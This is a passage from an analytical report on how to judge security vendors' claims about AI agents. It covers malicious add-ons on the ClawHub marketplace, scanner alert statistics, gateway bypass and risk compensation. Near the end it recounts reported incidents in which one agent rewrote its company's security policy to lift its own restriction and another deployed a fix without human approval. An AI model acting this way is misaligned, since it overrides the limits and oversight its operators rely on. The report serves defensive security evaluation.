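Other agents remained exposed to similar attacks. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that a dozen products had already shown the same weakness. Aim offered temporary protections to clients who used other agents, while everyone else got only the warning. Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he were introducing agents at a company. Copilot's customers could do little in response, since Microsoft had already repaired the flaw, but companies using other agents could limit what their agents read.

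In early 2026, the vendor Koi Security examined all 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the agent OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of these seemed to belong to one campaign. Koi wrote the report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent called Alex and ended it with a sales pitch. But Koi also published the full list of malicious add-ons, gave it to ClawHub, and released a tool that OpenClaw users could install to check add-ons against the list.

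ClawHub responded to Koi's findings within about a week. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) covered the findings on February 3, and *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) described the new checks six days later. OpenClaw said it would scan every add-on and rescan it daily, block downloads of those flagged as malicious, and put warnings on suspicious ones. All ClawHub users got these checks, whether or not they were Koi's customers.

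Koi deserves only part of the credit. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, says findings published in February prompted the scanning, and mentions work by Bitdefender and Trend Micro as well as Koi. Palo Alto Networks has since bought Koi, so it has an interest in presenting Koi's research as influential, but the timing supports its account.

Koi's later figures could have misled readers about the trend. On February 16, Koi announced that the number of malicious add-ons had more than doubled, to 824. By then ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 add-ons, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%. More malicious add-ons mean more work for ClawHub, but the share is closer to what a user choosing an add-on needs to know, although neither figure shows how many people installed a malicious add-on.

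### Too many warnings

People who see many warnings that lead to nothing may start ignoring them all, which is called alarm fatigue. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) shows how easily this could happen with agents' add-ons. Of 67,453 add-ons, ClawHub's system classed 25,504 (almost four in ten) as suspicious and 206 as malicious. With about 124 suspicious add-ons for every malicious one, many users might conclude that the "suspicious" label means little.

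The dataset also includes results from three scanners. Of the flagged add-ons, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% of the whole collection was flagged by all three. The scanners look for different things, so this doesn't mean that most of the warnings were wrong. NVIDIA's scanner, which looks for risky instructions to agents, flagged three-quarters of the suspicious add-ons but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal, which is better at recognising malicious code, flagged 150 of the 206.

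*ClawHub Security Signals* therefore recommends several layers of checks instead of relying on one scanner. That should catch more attacks, but it will also produce more warnings unless someone combines them sensibly. For example, if a scanner finds the same excessive permission in 50 copies of an agent, a company could fix the shared template once instead of handling 50 separate warnings.

The dataset counts warnings and does not record how people reacted to them, so it is direct evidence of noisy alarms but not of alarm fatigue. It also cannot show how common malicious add-ons are, because the scanners may have missed some and ClawHub had removed others.

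### Money spent on the wrong measure

Oliver Spence, chief executive of the security company Cybaverse, told EM360Tech that fear leads companies to buy products that they barely use. He said medium-sized companies typically have 30 to 40 security products, and argued that many would do better to get basic measures right. His view is plausible, but he also sells security. The number of products doesn't show why companies bought them or what they would otherwise have done with the money.

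EM360Tech also cites a survey in which 87% of security professionals said AI increases risk more than it reduces it, and treats this as a sign that buyers are sceptical of vendors' hype. Buyers may doubt that AI tools will protect them, but the result could equally mean that they believe vendors' warnings about AI.

A new product can look like good value because the buyer has neglected a cheaper fix. Suppose a company expects to lose $100,000 a year to agent incidents. It could spend $10,000 removing unnecessary permissions, which would halve the loss, and $40,000 a year on a product that would halve whatever loss it still faces. If the company buys the product first, it saves $50,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead. If it fixes the permissions first, the product saves only $25,000, which is less than it costs.

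A vendor's calculation that assumes the company has no other controls could be accurate and still lead to a poor purchase. However, it may make sense for a large company to buy the software before removing unnecessary permissions if it needs the software to find them.

To show that alarming content moves money away from basic measures, researchers would need to know companies' budgets before and after reading it, and roughly what the companies would have bought without it. Spence's account does not include such data, so this harm remains an inference in the case of agent products.

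### False reassurance after a purchase

A product can make a company less safe if the company relies on it too much. At the 2026 RSA Conference, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft announced gateways, which are checkpoints for agents' requests to other software. VentureBeat warned that a badly configured gateway can create false confidence if agents bypass it and reach their tools directly. The gateway's log would then show few problems because it covered only part of the traffic. A company can test for this by having each agent make a harmless request and checking that it appears in the log.

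People may also take more risks when they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths overall, because better-protected drivers drove less carefully and endangered others. Researchers have disputed the size of this effect ever since. Later studies generally found that seat belt laws saved lives, which suggests that riskier driving offset only part of the benefit, if any.

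If a filter stops a share s of attacks, the number of successful attacks stays the same when the company's agents face 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks as before. A filter that stops 60% of attacks therefore has no net benefit if attacks rise to 2.5 times their former number. For a filter that stops 20%, a 25% increase is enough.

Exaggerated protection claims make this problem worse. Suppose a company keeps its agents away from most outside email, so they meet ten attacks a year, all of which succeed. It buys a filter that is advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, then opens the whole inbox to its agents, which now meet 40 attacks a year. The company expects two to succeed. If the filter really stops 60%, 16 will succeed, up from ten before the company bought it.

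Taking more risk can be reasonable, since a company may buy protection so that it can use agents for more valuable work. It needs an accurate protection rate to decide whether that work is worth the extra danger. The evidence on cars shows that risk compensation is possible, but not how large the effect would be for agents. In EMA's survey, most companies were confident about their agents' access, but only a third kept it to a minimum. That is consistent with false reassurance, but it doesn't show that buying a product caused the confidence.

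Sellers can reduce the risk by stating what their products don't do. OpenClaw told users that an add-on may be unsafe even if its scan is clean, and advised them to check which permissions the add-on requests. In the same announcement, it promised to make OpenClaw "the most secure AI agent platform available". The specific warning is more useful to a buyer than the general promise.

The benefits of vendor content are easier to document than the harms. When a vendor reports a flaw in another company's product, there is usually a date and often a repair, and both companies may want to publicise it. When vendor content leads a customer to buy something unnecessary, there is rarely such a record. The documented cases therefore can't show whether vendor content helps more than it harms.

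### Four questions for judging vendor content

These questions can help a reader judge a vendor's warning or a developer's account of its own safeguards:

1. What happened, and can anyone outside the company check it?
2. How common is it, and how many agents, companies or add-ons did the company examine?
3. What would have prevented it, and can the reader do that without buying the company's product?
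4. What changed afterwards, and who benefited?

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another.

### A useful report and a weak one

Unit 42's mid-2026 report on ClawHub is useful to other security teams. It names and describes five malicious add-ons that were still available after ClawHub introduced scanning, and it lists digital fingerprints of malicious files so that teams can check their own systems for them. The report exaggerates once. It concludes that all five add-ons had passed existing detection tools, but says earlier that ClawHub's automated audit had returned no verdict on one of them.

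The report is good evidence that malicious add-ons could get through the scanning, but it is poor evidence of how many did. It does not give the number of add-ons that Unit 42 examined, so readers can't calculate how often the scanning failed. Five add-ons would be a tiny share of the tens of thousands on ClawHub, but Unit 42 may have missed others.

Readers can follow much of the advice in Unit 42's report without buying anything. The report suggests checking who published an add-on, reading its files, and comparing the outside addresses it contacts with those in its documentation. Reading every line would be too much work for many small companies, but they can choose to install fewer add-ons. The report also says that Palo Alto Networks' products, including the one it acquired with Koi, make customers "better protected", but gives no measurement to support this. Readers can trust the findings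 about the add-ons without accepting that claim.

After Unit 42 reported the five add-ons, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts involved, which helped everyone who used the marketplace. But publishing a finding is not always enough. Another vendor, JFrog, had publicly described one of the five in March, and that add-on was still available in mid-May.

Two stories that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told at the 2026 RSA Conference do much worse. As VentureBeat recounts them, an agent working for the head of a Fortune 50 company lacked permission to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. At another Fortune 50 company, 100 agents passed a software fix among themselves, and one of them made the change without human approval. Both companies found out only afterwards.

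Both stories are plausible, but VentureBeat's account includes no company names, dates or technical records, so outsiders can't check either one. It also doesn't mention any resulting damage. CrowdStrike may have had to protect its customers' identities, but it could have published an edited log without naming them, or said how many companies it had examined to find these two cases. Without that number, readers can't tell how often such things happen.

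The stories also support CrowdStrike's sales argument that watching agents' actions works better than judging their intent. VentureBeat wrote that every identity product launched that week had "missed" both incidents, but the incidents happened before those products launched. VentureBeat also noted that CrowdStrike's product could record a change to a policy file but had no dedicated rule for detecting an agent that rewrites its own limits.

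VentureBeat's own advice is more useful than the stories. VentureBeat advises companies to find every agent that can change security policies, and to identify those that can change the rules that govern their own behaviour. A company can do that without CrowdStrike's product, and removing the permission would have prevented the first incident if it happened as Kurtz described.
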